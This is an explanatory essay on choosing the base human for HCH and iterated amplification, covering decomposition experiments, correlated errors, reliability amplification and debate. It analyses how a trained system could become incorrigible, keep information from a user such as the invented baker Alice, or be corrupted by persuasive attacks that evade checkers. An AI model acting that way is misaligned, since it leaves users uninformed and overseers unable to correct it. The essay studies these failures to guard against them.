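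Ought found that questions which take one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split up this way, so most were unfinished when the session ended. Ought was confident that the same group could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". These were capable people working on a school exam, so the time limit probably contributed to their slowness. Ought concluded that 90 seconds made people frantic, and began to favour limiting how much each person could read and write, to perhaps 400 characters, rather than how long they could think.

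The participants also had trouble agreeing on how to behave, for example on whether someone who couldn't make good use of their remaining time should spend it anyway or hand it back. They wrote down proposed rules but never followed them consistently. HCH might do better, because copies of one person who has settled on a rule will all know it.

In Ought's second set of experiments, each person spent ten minutes on a programming puzzle, then handed their notes and code to someone who hadn't seen the puzzle before. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical problems that people solve by writing short programs. A typical one asks for the smallest cube whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. According to Ought, 98 people signed up, spent about 47 hours in total on 281 attempts at 40 problems, and solved four of the problems.

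The low score of four out of forty may partly reflect how little time each problem received: seven turns on average, or about 70 minutes of work, much of which went on reading. Ought also warned that some participants couldn't have solved these problems even alone and without interruption. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of splitting the work from that of the participants' mathematical ability. *Solving math problems by relay*, a later write-up, reports that the relay was less efficient than one person working alone. The organiser concluded that the relay provided little evidence about the larger question, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each explain the failures.

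One player wrote in the comments that they sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and that a few times they spent the whole ten minutes reading the problem and what others had tried. The best turns came when somebody had left a self-contained task. On one problem about prime numbers, an earlier player had asked in the notes for a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write that in ten minutes without understanding the rest. So the ability each person needs depends partly on how well the previous person divided the work. Ought found that people usually needed several attempts before they focused on preparing the problem for the next person instead of making as much progress as possible themselves.

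Ought later had participants judge arguments instead of answering questions. Each participant saw a single step of a short argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. The participants identified some of the bad arguments, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even though the arguments had only one to five steps. This suggests that the choice of person can change the answer even on very small pieces of work, though disagreement between different people doesn't show whether copies of a single person would be right.

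For a builder, the most informative experiment would be to measure what one candidate can solve alone in several hours, and then how much of that they can still solve when working in short turns. This is hard to test because people remember their earlier turns, but the candidate could partly avoid the problem by returning to their notes weeks later, after forgetting the task.

### Wentworth's critique

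John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks there is already plenty of discouraging evidence, because companies and other institutions have always divided intellectual work among many people and done it badly. He considers "credit assignment", or working out which contribution caused a success or failure, a major limiting factor. For example, if Alice's forecast turns out to be wrong, somebody has to find out which of several hundred small judgments caused the error.

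Wei Dai objected that each employee in a real institution wants more than their share of the credit and has a reason to distort the record, whereas the copies of one person in HCH have the same interests. Economic theories of why organisations are inefficient mostly assume that people want different things, and Dai argued that most of the inefficiency in those theories would disappear without that assumption.

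Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about 20 people who broadly shared a goal, and they still had many coordination problems. He also argued that people tend to hide evidence against their own answers by reflex, without any plan to gain by it, and that copies of H would do so too. An answer whose weak points are hidden looks more convincing, so it is more likely to be passed up the tree. This suggests looking for an H who habitually volunteers what is wrong with their own answers.

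Another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic whose residents trusted each other to be honest but still spent hours every week negotiating rules about what each of them could do. The arguments mostly stopped once each person paid the house a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they incurred. Before that, despite their honesty and goodwill, the residents could not tell how much an activity mattered to someone else.

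Dai replied that laborious negotiation need not be a problem for HCH, which in theory has unlimited labour. Someone else suggested that 90 or 99 per cent of the work could go on management, monitoring and training. The example tree would still have about 30,000 person-years left for the actual question, so this overhead wouldn't make HCH unworkable. Wentworth responded that the same copies have to do the managing, and that managing such a system well seems about as hard as the alignment problem.

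Neither side has evidence that fits HCH closely. The startups Wentworth describes had aligned people but not unlimited labour or identical copies, and Dai's argument relies on economic models that leave out how hard it is for workers to understand one another's work. Wentworth's examples still show that choosing an H with good motives won't by itself make the copies work well together.

### Splitting work between language models

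Unlike people, language models can begin every turn with no memory of the last one. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) used this to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each model call worked out just one move. Several calls voted on each move, and the system accepted an answer once it led the others by enough votes. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

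The mathematics of voting gives another kind of threshold. Take the simple case where there is one right answer and one wrong one, each vote is right with probability p, votes are independent, and the winner is the first answer to lead by k votes. The right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each worker is right 99 per cent of the time (p = 0.99) and an answer needs a lead of four votes to win, the vote goes wrong about once in 96 million moves, which gives a 99 per cent chance of finishing the whole puzzle. Without voting, the same worker has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through the first hundred moves. But voting lowers accuracy when workers are wrong more often than right. If p is 0.4, the right answer wins only about 16 per cent of the time. So many mediocre workers can be extremely reliable together, as long as each is right more often than wrong on their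 small piece.

HCH can't use this method directly, because exact copies of H given the same question will all vote the same way. More importantly, the researchers divided the task into single moves and supplied the strategy for choosing them. The result is strong evidence that weak parts can carry out a long plan, but nobody in Yudkowsky's example has a plan to carry out.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, left more of the splitting to the model. The model writes code to search a very long document and cut it up, and it can call other models to read the pieces, rather than reading the whole document directly. This is close to Ought's idea of pointers. The researchers found that this method handled inputs up to about a hundred times longer than the model could normally take in, and that it often gave better answers on shorter inputs too. The model does discover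 a decomposition here, but a fairly easy one, because a long document already has sections and entries to divide it by. A new branch of mathematics would be harder to split up because it doesn't come in labelled parts.

The same researchers reported that, in small trials, weaker models did poorly with this arrangement when they couldn't code well enough. Reading one passage and answering a question about it takes much less ability than deciding how to search a whole archive. An engineer can give the first job to a cheap model and the second to a better one. HCH gives both jobs to the same person, so a builder has to choose an H who can do the harder one.

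## Finding the faults that every copy shares

An H who is good at dividing up hard questions will still make mistakes. Some are random lapses, as when H misreads a figure that H would usually read correctly. Others are shared faults, which every copy makes on the same input because they come from what H believes or how H thinks. Builders can remove most random lapses by having several copies do the same work, but this doesn't remove shared faults, so builders have to find those in H beforehand or design the system so that they do little harm.

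### Five votes

Suppose five copies answer the same question and the majority decides. Each copy is wrong on 1 per cent of questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three copies happen to err on the same question:

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

If five copies of the base human each get 1% of questions wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about once in 100,000 questions. If the copies instead share half of their errors, all five give the same wrong answer on one question in 200, and using 500 copies would not help with those questions. Because the vote is unanimous, the wrong answer also looks more trustworthy than a right answer from which one copy dissented by accident.

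*Optimal Jury Design For Homogeneous Juries With Correlated Votes* (Kaniovski and Zaigraev, 2009) analyses juries whose members are equally competent but tend to err together. More correlation makes a correct verdict less likely if the voting rule requires few votes, and more likely if it requires many. In the example, all five copies give the right answer on 95 per cent of questions when their errors are independent and on 97 per cent when they share half of them, because the shared errors fall on fewer questions. But requiring unanimity is still a poor defence, because five copies with shared errors would all be wrong on one question in 200, compared with about one in ten billion for independent copies.

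Because exact copies all vote the same way, voting only helps if the builder introduces some variation. The copies could see the question in different words, or come from recordings of H on different days. This helps with mistakes that depend on the wording or on H's mood, but not with gaps in H's knowledge, such as never having heard of compound interest.

Software engineers have tried to make failures more independent by having separate teams write versions of the same program. In experiments, the versions failed together more often than independence would predict. Industrial experience has been more encouraging, although it takes years to accumulate. Copies of one person start out less independent than separate teams because they share the same education and blind spots.

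The two kinds of error also affect training differently. A neural network can learn to recognise handwritten digits even with twenty random labels for every correct one, provided the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. But if the person labelling always writes 7 for a certain style of 1, the network learns to label that style as 7. A careless H may therefore do less damage than a consistent H who keeps making the same mistake.

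### Reliability amplification

Random lapses add up in a deep tree if nobody catches them, as they would over the many moves of the Towers of Hanoi.

Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might have an irresistible urge to do harm. That would be a negligible risk in a colleague, but the example tree's 1.1 billion person-days would include about 1,100 such days. Roughly 1,000 would fall on the bottom row and 100 on the row above, while the copy at the top would have a one-in-a-million chance of being affected.

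He calls his remedy "reliability amplification", which means combining several copies that usually behave well into a team that behaves well more often. In the simplest version, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. Each then approves as many of the three proposals as they like, and the system picks at random among those with the most approvals.

Suppose each of the three copies has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupted. Two or more will be corrupted about once in 3,400 decisions, and then the method fails. Exactly one will be corrupted about 3 per cent of the time. If the two sound copies can't tell which proposal is bad, they choose it a third of the time, and the overall failure rate stays at 1 per cent. If they recognise it nine times in ten and otherwise choose at random, the failure rate falls to about one in 780. Builders can reduce it further by combining teams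 into larger ones. Christiano uses a figure of one lapse in a billion days for an improved team. At that rate, the example tree would contain about one bad day instead of 1,100.

The improvement comes almost entirely from H's ability to spot a bad proposal from someone who writes and reasons exactly like H. Christiano describes several other conditions:

- The copies have to be able to settle on one good answer. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and every copy insists on its own, there may be no way to pick out the bad one and the error rate never falls below 1 per cent.
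- On a long task, the copies need a joint plan. If they adopt one copy's private plan at the first step, they depend on that copy for every later step.
- A corrupted copy must not be much cleverer than the others, or it will win the discussion. Copies of one person should meet this condition.

The discussion also takes time away from the question, which is a serious problem when each copy has only a day or fifteen minutes. For reliability, it is therefore better to choose an H who writes plans that others can pick up and who will drop a good idea for an equally good one without a long argument.

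A reader pointed out that these methods rely on independent results and that three identical agents gain nothing by voting, and Christiano agreed. He uses "attack" for an input that makes a person consistently stop cooperating, whether or not anybody designed it to. For example, a clever argument might convince a copy that sabotaging the collaboration is right. If ten copies read the same argument, all ten become saboteurs and will presumably approve each other's proposals. Christiano's separate remedy for attacks is to divide questions into pieces too simple to contain one.

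### A harmless habit

A shared fault can be a small mistake by a well-meaning H. For example, H might treat any risk below 1 in 1,000 as zero. This is sensible in everyday life, because nobody can plan for every remote possibility.

Someone asks the tree how likely it is that at least one part of a large structure will fail this year. The structure has 1,000 parts, which fail independently, and each has a 0.05 per cent chance of failing. The top H divides the structure into ten sections, the next copies divide each section into ten assemblies, and the copies below them divide each assembly into ten parts. Each copy on the bottom row correctly works out that its part has a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing, rounds this to zero, and reports zero. The copies above combine the zeros, and the tree answers that there is no risk. The true chance is

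1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

The size of the individual errors isn't the problem. Compare H with a much more erratic person, who reports either zero or 0.1 per cent for each part, at random:

| What each copy reports for its part | Error on each part | The tree's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | None | 39% |
| 0% every time | 0.05 percentage points | 0% |
| 0% or 0.1%, at random | 0.05 percentage points | Usually 37% to 41% |

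The erratic person is exactly as wrong as H on every single part, yet produces a good answer overall because the errors mostly cancel.

The answer also depends on how H divides the question. An assembly of ten parts has about a 0.5 per cent chance of a failure, well above H's cut-off. If the copies had estimated the risk for whole assemblies, H would have reported it and the tree would have answered 39 per cent. A builder who tested H only on assemblies would therefore miss the fault. It appears when the questions become small enough, and decomposition is meant to produce small questions.

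A builder who knows about the habit can easily correct it by telling H to report small risks as numbers. Other faults are harder to recognise because they look like good practice. Christiano gives the example of a copy who asks "What does the user want?", receives a description of the user's values, and then asks "What behaviour is best according to those values?" Together, these questions lead the system to optimise for a fixed description of the user's values, and it may no longer keep the user informed or accept correction.

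Christiano says that to avoid this, H must be sensible and also understand which kinds of optimisation stop a system being corrigible. He thinks a sufficiently paranoid person might conceivably manage it already, but he mainly hopes that researchers will come to understand the problem better. A builder can't find this fault by checking H's character, because a kind and careful person who has never heard of the problem would probably ask both questions.

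### Answers that confirm themselves

Some errors depend on how H treats the answers of other copies. HCH has to satisfy the equation

A(q) = H(q, A)

where A(q) is the system's answer to question q, and H(q, A) is what H would answer after consulting the system. Mathematicians call a set of answers that satisfies such an equation a "fixed point". As mentioned earlier, HCH may have several. The commenter who raised this under Christiano's post on HCH also imagined a system that is irrationally convinced that God exists and that nobody can communicate the proof. Every copy who asks hears the same thing, and none of them has a proof to check.

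H's temperament partly determines whether this can happen. Say H wants to know the chance that a bridge design is safe. H has an independent estimate, e, and asks another copy the same question, who replies x. H then reports a weighted average, where w is the weight on the other copy's reply:

new answer = w × x + (1 − w) × e

If w is below 1, the only consistent answer is e. Each level of the tree multiplies the remaining error by w. If H gives both figures equal weight, ten levels reduce an initial error to about a thousandth of its size. If H puts 90 per cent of the weight on the other copy, about a third of the error remains after ten levels. If H repeats what the other copy said, every answer is consistent.

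A more realistic H might be swayed by agreement, reporting 90 per cent when another copy says anything above 50, and 10 per cent otherwise. Both 90 and 10 are fixed points, and H's own evidence about the bridge has no effect on either. In a tree of limited depth, the copies at the bottom have to answer alone, so the tree gives one answer. But if the bottom copy says 51 per cent, the copy above says 90, and so does every copy from there to the top.

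Early in training, an H who gives too much weight to confident statements may fail to ignore the untrained model's random answers. This is a reason to choose someone who forms an opinion before asking for other people's and who can say "nobody here has actually checked this". Vaniver suggested in the same thread that H could also pass down a record of the questions asked so far, so that a copy could notice when A depends on B, B depends on C, and C depends on A. The record would help, but it would also give each copy more text to read, some of which might contain an attack.

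### Human safety problems

Wei Dai's warning that people can go wrong in unfamiliar situations isn't limited to particular habits. He compares people with machine-learning systems, which often fail when their inputs differ from their training data. People can also design inputs, called "adversarial examples", to make such a system behave badly. Dai calls the equivalent weaknesses in human values and judgement "human safety problems".

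He said he now thought that people probably behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, with bad behaviour all around it. He had previously compared bad human judgement to a software bug, which shows up in rare cases. An HCH tree would run into such bugs only occasionally, but if H's good sense covers only a small region, a tree that moves into unfamiliar territory may get bad answers almost everywhere.

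In one of Dai's examples, a person playing a computer game discovers that it has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be sentient, and has to decide whether it's acceptable to switch the game off. Our instincts formed without any case like this, so it's unclear why we should trust them. Leaving the game running isn't necessarily safe either, because the computer could perhaps do more good running something else. A copy of H might meet a question like this during ordinary work, with nobody to tell it that the question is unusual.

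AI systems could also create such situations unintentionally. Dai suggested that an AI trying hard to find out what people most want would in effect be searching for adversarial examples to their values. It might offer something like a much stronger version of video-game addiction, or an extremely persuasive but wrong moral argument.

One reader thought the comparison with machine learning was weaker than it seemed, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a problem is beyond them. Explicit reasoning has worked well far outside the environment in which humans evolved, while machine-learning models can fail on inputs very close to their training data. Dai agreed that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. But he said both can be wrong in the same direction, especially when someone wants a particular conclusion,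 and people are sometimes so confident in one that they let it override the other. He suggested that cults and conspiracy theories exploit these weaknesses, and doubted that intuition and reasoning would still check each other under much stronger pressure.

Dai had described moral and philosophical reflection as a human safety mechanism, but another reader replied that reflection was the dangerous part. The reader argued that someone might develop a grand theory that requires killing a whole class of people, and have only a gut feeling as a reason to stop. Dai replied that gut feelings are trained on a narrow range of cases. Both probably describe real failures. A good H would treat a conflict between instinct and argument as a reason to stop and report it to the copy above, instead of always following one or the other.

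Christiano agreed that people behave badly on some inputs. He described his disagreement with Dai as mild and quantitative, about how important this problem is compared with others and how much extra work on it would achieve. He also found the comparison with machine-learning security less useful because he thought the available solutions were different.

Dai still held his view in November 2025. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, his list of risks he has tried to explain to others, includes human safety problems caused by unfamiliar situations. He lists power granted by AI that corrupts people's values, or reveals what they were really like, and AI systems that manipulate people intentionally or by accident. In the comments, he says that Christiano acknowledged some of his criticisms of iterated amplification and attempted solutions that Dai is "not convinced really work".

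A commenter on the same list argued that the longer a problem has existed without anyone describing clearly how it would cause a catastrophe, the less likely it is to cause one. This is a reasonable challenge, because Dai's argument doesn't establish how large the region of good judgement is for a careful, well-briefed person. But a builder only needs to know how one candidate behaves on the questions the tree will ask.

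### Asking the copies to check

HCH can devote a lot of labour to finding H's mistakes. A copy can ask another copy "How might someone like me get this wrong?", and that copy can spend a day reading about common errors of judgement. For the structure with 1,000 parts, a copy might look up what fraction of similar structures have a part fail each year. If it is about four in ten, an estimate of zero is obviously wrong, and other copies can trace the error back to the rounding.

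This check succeeds because the failure records don't depend on H's habit. A copy who checked the answer by adding up the parts again would round each one to zero and confirm the mistake. But there may be no records for a new kind of structure, and there is often nothing comparable to look up for moral questions.

An attack creates a different problem, because the copy checking an argument has to read it. If the argument corrupts anyone like H who reads it, the checker will report that it is sound. A checker might avoid this by reading only a summary, but whoever writes the summary still has to read the argument.

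H may also regard the fault as good sense. An H who rounds small risks to zero could find a copy's report of a 0.05 per cent risk fussy and tell the copy to leave such risks out. Dai's December 2025 essay *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* notes a related difficulty, that a corrigible AI would often have to accept "correction" from people who are wrong about very important matters, which is hard to justify if the AI understands those matters better. A trained model might work out the 39 per cent correctly, and H might then correct it to zero. The basin of attraction described earlier relies on people's corrections being improvements.

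Even when the copies check honestly, H can easily overestimate how much they have established. Suppose each check has a 10 per cent chance of missing a certain flaw. Five independent checks would all miss it one time in 100,000, but five copies who miss it for the same reason would all miss it one time in ten. If the H at the top treats their reports as independent, H will be far too confident that the design is safe.

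*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes a similar argument about using AI agents to do safety research. Even correct pieces of research could add up to an overconfident safety assessment. Agents' outputs may be more correlated than human researchers' because the agents share weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data and training processes. The paper also argues that optimisation will probably concentrate the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. These are arguments about what is likely, not measurements. The argument about correlation seems even stronger for HCH, where the copies share everything.

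The post version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* says that existing methods of supervising AI by splitting up tasks or staging debates may fail because they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence. A builder can reduce the problem by teaching H to ask where each report came from, so that H counts reports from ten copies who read the same table as one piece of evidence.

### How much testing is enough

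Christiano proposed searching directly for attacks on H before relying on H, and continuing to search while collecting training data. For his estimates, he assumed H was a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher, already briefed on every problem anyone could think of. A tester who invents a query every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week produces about 200,000 a year, so ten testers produce about 2 million. He thought builders could easily test whether 100 million random queries contain an attack. He would be surprised if such a search found an attack that worked on a careful overseer, and if it did, he suspected builders could strengthen the overseer against it.

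The testers would choose his "random" questions using many strategies, such as thinking of events in their lives and asking about them, rather than by generating random letters. About half the time they would choose a question and then take one of the subquestions that comes up in answering it. This is a good way to test a base human because most copies in a tree see only subquestions.

But a clean result proves less than one might expect. If H fails on a fraction p of queries, the chance that n independent random queries reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p for which this chance is still at least 5 per cent is roughly

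p ≈ 3 / n

This is the highest failure rate consistent with a test with no failures, at 95 per cent confidence. The table applies it to the example tree, counting one query for each of its 1.1 billion copies.

| Random queries without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures in the example tree at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1.5 per million | About 1,700 |
| 100 million | 0.03 per million | About 33 |
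| 3.3 billion | 0.0009 per million | About 1 |

Ten testers would need about 50 years to produce 100 million queries at Christiano's pace, and nearly 1,700 years to produce 3.3 billion. He noted that a tester might generate many queries at once, which would shorten the work. Engineers have a similar problem with software on which lives depend. The usual target is a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours, and it is extremely difficult to confirm rates this low.

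There is also only one H to answer, and ten testers working at that pace produce a query every three seconds, much faster than anyone can reply. Christiano proposes testing H only on the candidate attacks, so the testers must first pick out the queries that look dangerous. A clean result then depends on their judgement as well as H's, and no tester looking for attacks would pick out a question about a bolt with a 0.05 per cent chance of failing.

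Deliberate searching should find attacks faster than random sampling. Christiano guessed that even a little selection would find them 10 to 1,000 times more often. If so, 2 million well-chosen queries could find as many attacks as 20 million to 2 billion random ones, but only for the kinds of attack that the testers think to try.

Human testers may not think of the most effective attacks on H. If AI systems can find persuasive arguments that people miss, the testers may approve an H whom an AI system could corrupt, so they should use the strongest AI systems available to write attacks.

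### Which questions to test

The calculations above also assume that the test queries resemble the questions H will receive inside the tree. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a May 2025 post by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains why they may not. The post is about debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judges the small questions on which the argument depends. Like HCH, debate can be thought of as a tree with human answers at the ends of its branches.

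UK AISI considers the assumption that the human is wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Whether this is true depends on which set of questions we use to measure the fraction. We might use the questions people normally receive, or the questions that reach the human once the debaters have learned to play well. Skilled debaters might steer towards strange questions that are very rare in normal life, and the human could be wrong about most of them.

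In HCH this can happen without anybody steering. Suppose one everyday question in 10,000 concerns a risk below 1 in 1,000. The H who rounds such risks to zero could score 99.99 per cent on a test of everyday questions. In the tree that assesses the structure, all 1,000 copies on the bottom row receive such a question and get it wrong.

UK AISI proposes a rule that would make debates less sensitive to such errors. The debater attacking a claim may choose a set of questions, covering at most the fraction ε, and replace the human's answers to them with any others. The other debater can then win only with an argument that still holds after the changes, at least in the ideal case where both debaters have unlimited ability. An argument that the structure is safe because 1,000 copies reported zero would fail, since the opponent could replace those zeros. An argument that also used the failure records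 of similar structures might still hold.

A commenter suspected that the rule is too strict. If the opponent can choose the set after seeing the main question, the set may contain the human's answers to every relevant question, because those questions are a tiny fraction of all possible questions. In that case, almost no difficult claim would survive. The commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without known correct answers to compare with the human's.

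The respondent answered that a larger, more expert team with more time can sometimes supply better answers for comparison, if the builders know which collection of questions to use. Otherwise, the builders could increase ε, the allowance for human error, until the system stops making progress on useful work, then reduce it a little. The respondent admitted that this "isn't amazing". It sets ε by how much error the system can tolerate, which may be much less than H's actual error rate.

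UK AISI points out that builders can read the actual questions from the trained system's behaviour. Someone choosing H can apply this now by building a small version of the tree, collecting the questions that reach the copies, and testing H on those instead of on everyday questions. The builder will need to repeat the test as the system improves, because better helpers will lead H to ask different questions.

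Testing is much simpler if the possible inputs form a small, fixed set, as they do in designs that limit what each copy may see. If there were 100,000 permitted inputs and each took 30 seconds, H could answer them all in about 830 hours, or roughly five months of work. If the testers instead drew an input at random 100,000 times, they would miss about 37 per cent of the set, and the tree might use any of the missed inputs a million times.

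A complete check leaves no unseen inputs, so the 3/n rule no longer applies. It also doesn't matter how often the tree uses each input, as long as H answers all of them well. H might still answer correctly during the test and slip later, but voting can deal with most of these random lapses.

The people checking still have to recognise a bad answer. If H says that a single bolt has practically no chance of failing this year, most checkers would accept the answer. To catch the fault, a checker has to ask what would happen if 1,000 copies said the same thing about 1,000 bolts and another copy combined their replies.

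## Deciding how much to leave to the human's own judgement

A kind and capable base human, H, can pass every test and still train a system that resists correction. H's good intentions shape how each copy of H handles a single question, but whether people can correct the system depends on how the answers to many questions combine. Builders therefore have to decide how much H should rely on common sense, how much H should follow rules that other people worked out beforehand, and how much of each question H should see.

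### Two innocent questions

Suppose one copy answers "What does the user want?" by reporting that Alice is happy to share control of her bakery with a partner, but leaves out that it is only 80 per cent sure. A second copy, asked "What behaviour is best according to those values?", then looks for the best plan for someone who is happy to share control.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a partner is worth £10,000 to Alice if she is happy to share control and costs her £15,000 if she isn't, while the loan is worth £6,000 either way. Asking her takes £50 worth of her time, and if she objects to a partner, she gets the loan.

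| Plan | Expected value if H keeps the 80 per cent estimate | Expected value if H treats the report as settled |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in the partner without asking | £5,000 | £10,000 |
| Take the loan without asking | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| Ask Alice first | £9,150 | £9,150 |

Asking Alice is easily the best plan if H keeps the estimate, but it is £850 worse than saying nothing if H treats the report as settled. In the second case, the system can still predict a one-in-five chance that she will object, but her objection now looks like a mistake that would cost £4,000. Together, the two copies have produced a reason to keep something from her, although neither wanted to.

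William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, described the danger similarly in the comments on Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018). If the copies who choose the plan understand the user better than the copies who described her values, they can foresee her objection, and their plan scores better if she never finds out. Saunders wondered whether better descriptions or gentler optimisation would solve this. Christiano didn't think so, and said of the second question, "It's just not a good question to be asking."

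He would have H ask what to do given that the description is H's best guess about the user's values. Anyone answering that question has a reason to consult Alice, because the guess may be wrong. H also has to remember that the guess is about *Alice's* values, which is why her objection counts as evidence. If a copy working backwards from a goal reaches a step such as preventing Alice from interfering, it should notice that the step is bad.

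In Christiano's other example, H should never ask "What is the fastest way to make the user some toast?" because the fastest way might be to leave the toaster on all night with the smoke alarm disconnected. H could instead ask for the fastest corrigible way, or for the fastest way along with its pros and cons. Christiano wanted the same copy to work out the pros and cons while devising the method. If another copy did this afterwards, the plan would already have been optimized for speed, and its safety would depend on someone spotting every dangerous shortcut.

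Christiano wrote in the same thread that "just because H is aligned doesn't mean the AI they train is aligned." A huge organisation of well-meaning people can pursue a goal none of them wants, and a long calculation carried out by one well-meaning person can likewise end up directed at a goal that person doesn't want. He concluded that builders need to find out which properties H must have for the trained system to be aligned, then make sure H has them. But he admitted he didn't know exactly what the overseer should do to be corrigible. He also expected that a tree that did everything corrigibly would need to be larger to reach the same performance.

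This knowledge seems hard to pass on. Dai and Saunders had both studied the scheme closely, yet both misunderstood Christiano's original example. Dai had assumed that a description of someone's values would include any uncertainty about them, and he guessed that more than 80 per cent of readers were confused too. A builder can't expect a kind person who is new to the scheme to avoid a mistake that specialists had trouble recognising when they read about it.

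### Three ways to fill the role

Saunders has described three ways to fill H's place in the tree, which differ mainly in who does the thinking about safety.

The simplest option is to hire someone, Bob, through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and leave him to his common sense. The argument for safety is that Bob means well, thinks in human concepts, and writes in ordinary language that other people can check. Saunders agreed that this might be safer than a calculation with no people in it, but he would find it hard to trust such a system as it grew. Bob could hand control to an unsafe process without realising it. For example, he might try to make predictions with the "universal prior", a theoretical method that weighs every possible computer program as an explanation of the evidence. Some of those programs could be harmful, but Bob has no reason to suspect this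 unless someone has told him.

Alternatively, a team of safety researchers can write a manual on how to split up questions corrigibly, test it on people like Bob, and check his work. Bob studies and applies the manual, so the argument depends mostly on the team's knowledge, and Bob mainly has to be diligent and honest. The team needs him because nobody could write down every answer that the manual implies. Saunders compares this to how people can learn to translate any ten-word English sentence into German, though a list of all such sentences and their translations would be impossibly long. The manual fails when the team hasn't foreseen a situation, or when Bob takes a rule to mean something the team didn't intend. A reader worried that small differences in how people understand words would build up as messages passed through the tree. Saunders thought definitions and examples in the manual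 could limit this.

The team can also do without Bob. It writes a table of, say, 100 million questions that it believes cover all human reasoning, and gives each question a list of subquestions and a short piece of code for combining the replies. The "human" in HCH is then a program that looks up entries in this table. Nobody's temperament matters once the table exists, so the argument depends entirely on whether the team wrote the entries correctly. A wrong entry is wrong every time the tree uses it. At five minutes per entry, writing the table would take over 8 million hours, or more than 4,000 working years.

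### One order of flour

Suppose Alice writes to each of these systems, "Cut what I spend on flour, and don't bother me with the details." She spends £10,000 a year on it.

Bob without a manual asks what Alice wants, and another Bob replies that she wants lower bills and no interruptions. He then asks which plan is best for someone who wants those things. The answer is a three-year contract with a large mill at a 15 per cent discount. The contract renews automatically, and the mill sends notices to an address she never checks. This saves her £1,500 a year without interrupting her. Every Bob in the tree has done what she asked, but if prices fall or she changes her recipes, she may not discover for months that she is tied to the mill.

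Under the manual, Bob must treat his idea of what Alice wants as a guess and warn her about any contract that lasts more than a year. He recommends a three-month trial and sends her a one-line summary. Then another mill offers 36 one-month contracts, starting now or later, each with a £100 cancellation charge. A different Bob checks each contract, sees that it lasts a month and costs little to cancel, and approves it. Cancelling them all would cost Alice £3,600. A Bob who saw all 36 together would probably object, even though no rule required him to.

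The lookup table contains questions such as "Can this person cancel this agreement before this date?", with answers the team has checked in advance. If the team has also anticipated contracts in a series, the table will catch them reliably, even when a person would be tired. But if Alice types "flower" instead of "flour", the system will use the table's entry for flowers and find her a cheaper florist. Bob would see the mistake at once, with or without a manual.

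Saunders suggested that the team could add misspelt versions of every question and perhaps a thousand sanity checks. One check might be whether a bakery would spend nearly £200 a week on this item, which should at least catch the mistake involving the florist. He accepted that the team would still need some way to correct every kind of mistaken reasoning.

### Why use a person at all?

Dai objected that the manual and the table give up one attraction of Christiano's approach. Daniel Dewey, another researcher, had argued that learning to reason from people should cope better with unexpected problems, because researchers wouldn't have to notice and solve every important problem of reasoning before building the system. If Bob only carries out the team's instructions, the researchers have to do that after all. Saunders agreed "to some extent", but replied that a huge table has room for many extra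 checks that a short mathematical theory of reasoning would lack, and that a Bob with a manual can still use some judgement.

In the discussion of his essay, Dai took the objection further. Saunders had argued that although each copy sees little and thinks briefly, preparation has no such limit. Builders could spend years training H, listing the ways that small questions can mislead, and testing H on difficult ones. This would happen in ordinary circumstances, where people's judgement is fairly reliable. So a builder should ask whether a community of researchers with plenty of time could teach someone to find an ambiguity, rather than whether that person would find it unaided in 15 minutes.

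Dai could think of only one way to train people who see only tiny inputs to understand a user and detect ambiguities, which was to teach them to carry out an algorithm by hand. They would then be "human transistors", and it would be simpler to program a computer. Christiano gave two reasons for still using iterated amplification. First, the algorithm might be far too slow to run directly, in which case training could produce a fast approximation. Second, even people restricted to small inputs can do much more than a hand-written program. He considered the first reason more important, but it is a reason to use the training loop and would apply even if H were not human.

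Christiano has estimated that if amplification works well, there is about a 50 per cent chance that it will use an explicit "core" of reasoning that people understand, and about the same chance that it will use a messy one learned from humans. If these guesses are right, H's personality would hardly matter in about half of the cases where amplification succeeds, and the builder's important choice in those cases would be who writes the core.

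### Limiting what each copy sees

Most descriptions of HCH assume high-bandwidth oversight, in which H can read whatever fits into the time available, typically between 15 minutes and a day. H can accept any request in ordinary language and is mainly required to try to help. This makes HCH vulnerable, because a copy of H corrupted by an attack can pass the attack on in its replies.

Low-bandwidth oversight restricts each copy of H to inputs from a small, fixed set, including the original question and replies from other copies. H can handle longer messages only through pointers.

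Christiano calls the purpose of this restriction "security amplification", meaning that a group of copies should be harder to attack than any one of them. Suppose we could measure how complicated a question is, the simplest attack on H has a complexity of 40, and copies can split any question into pieces with a complexity of 30 or less. If a message with a complexity of 200 arrives, each copy reads only pieces that are too simple to contain an attack. An attacker needs something more elaborate that works on the group as a whole. The builder can make a larger group out of these groups, and repeat this until, ideally, nobody could find an attack that works.

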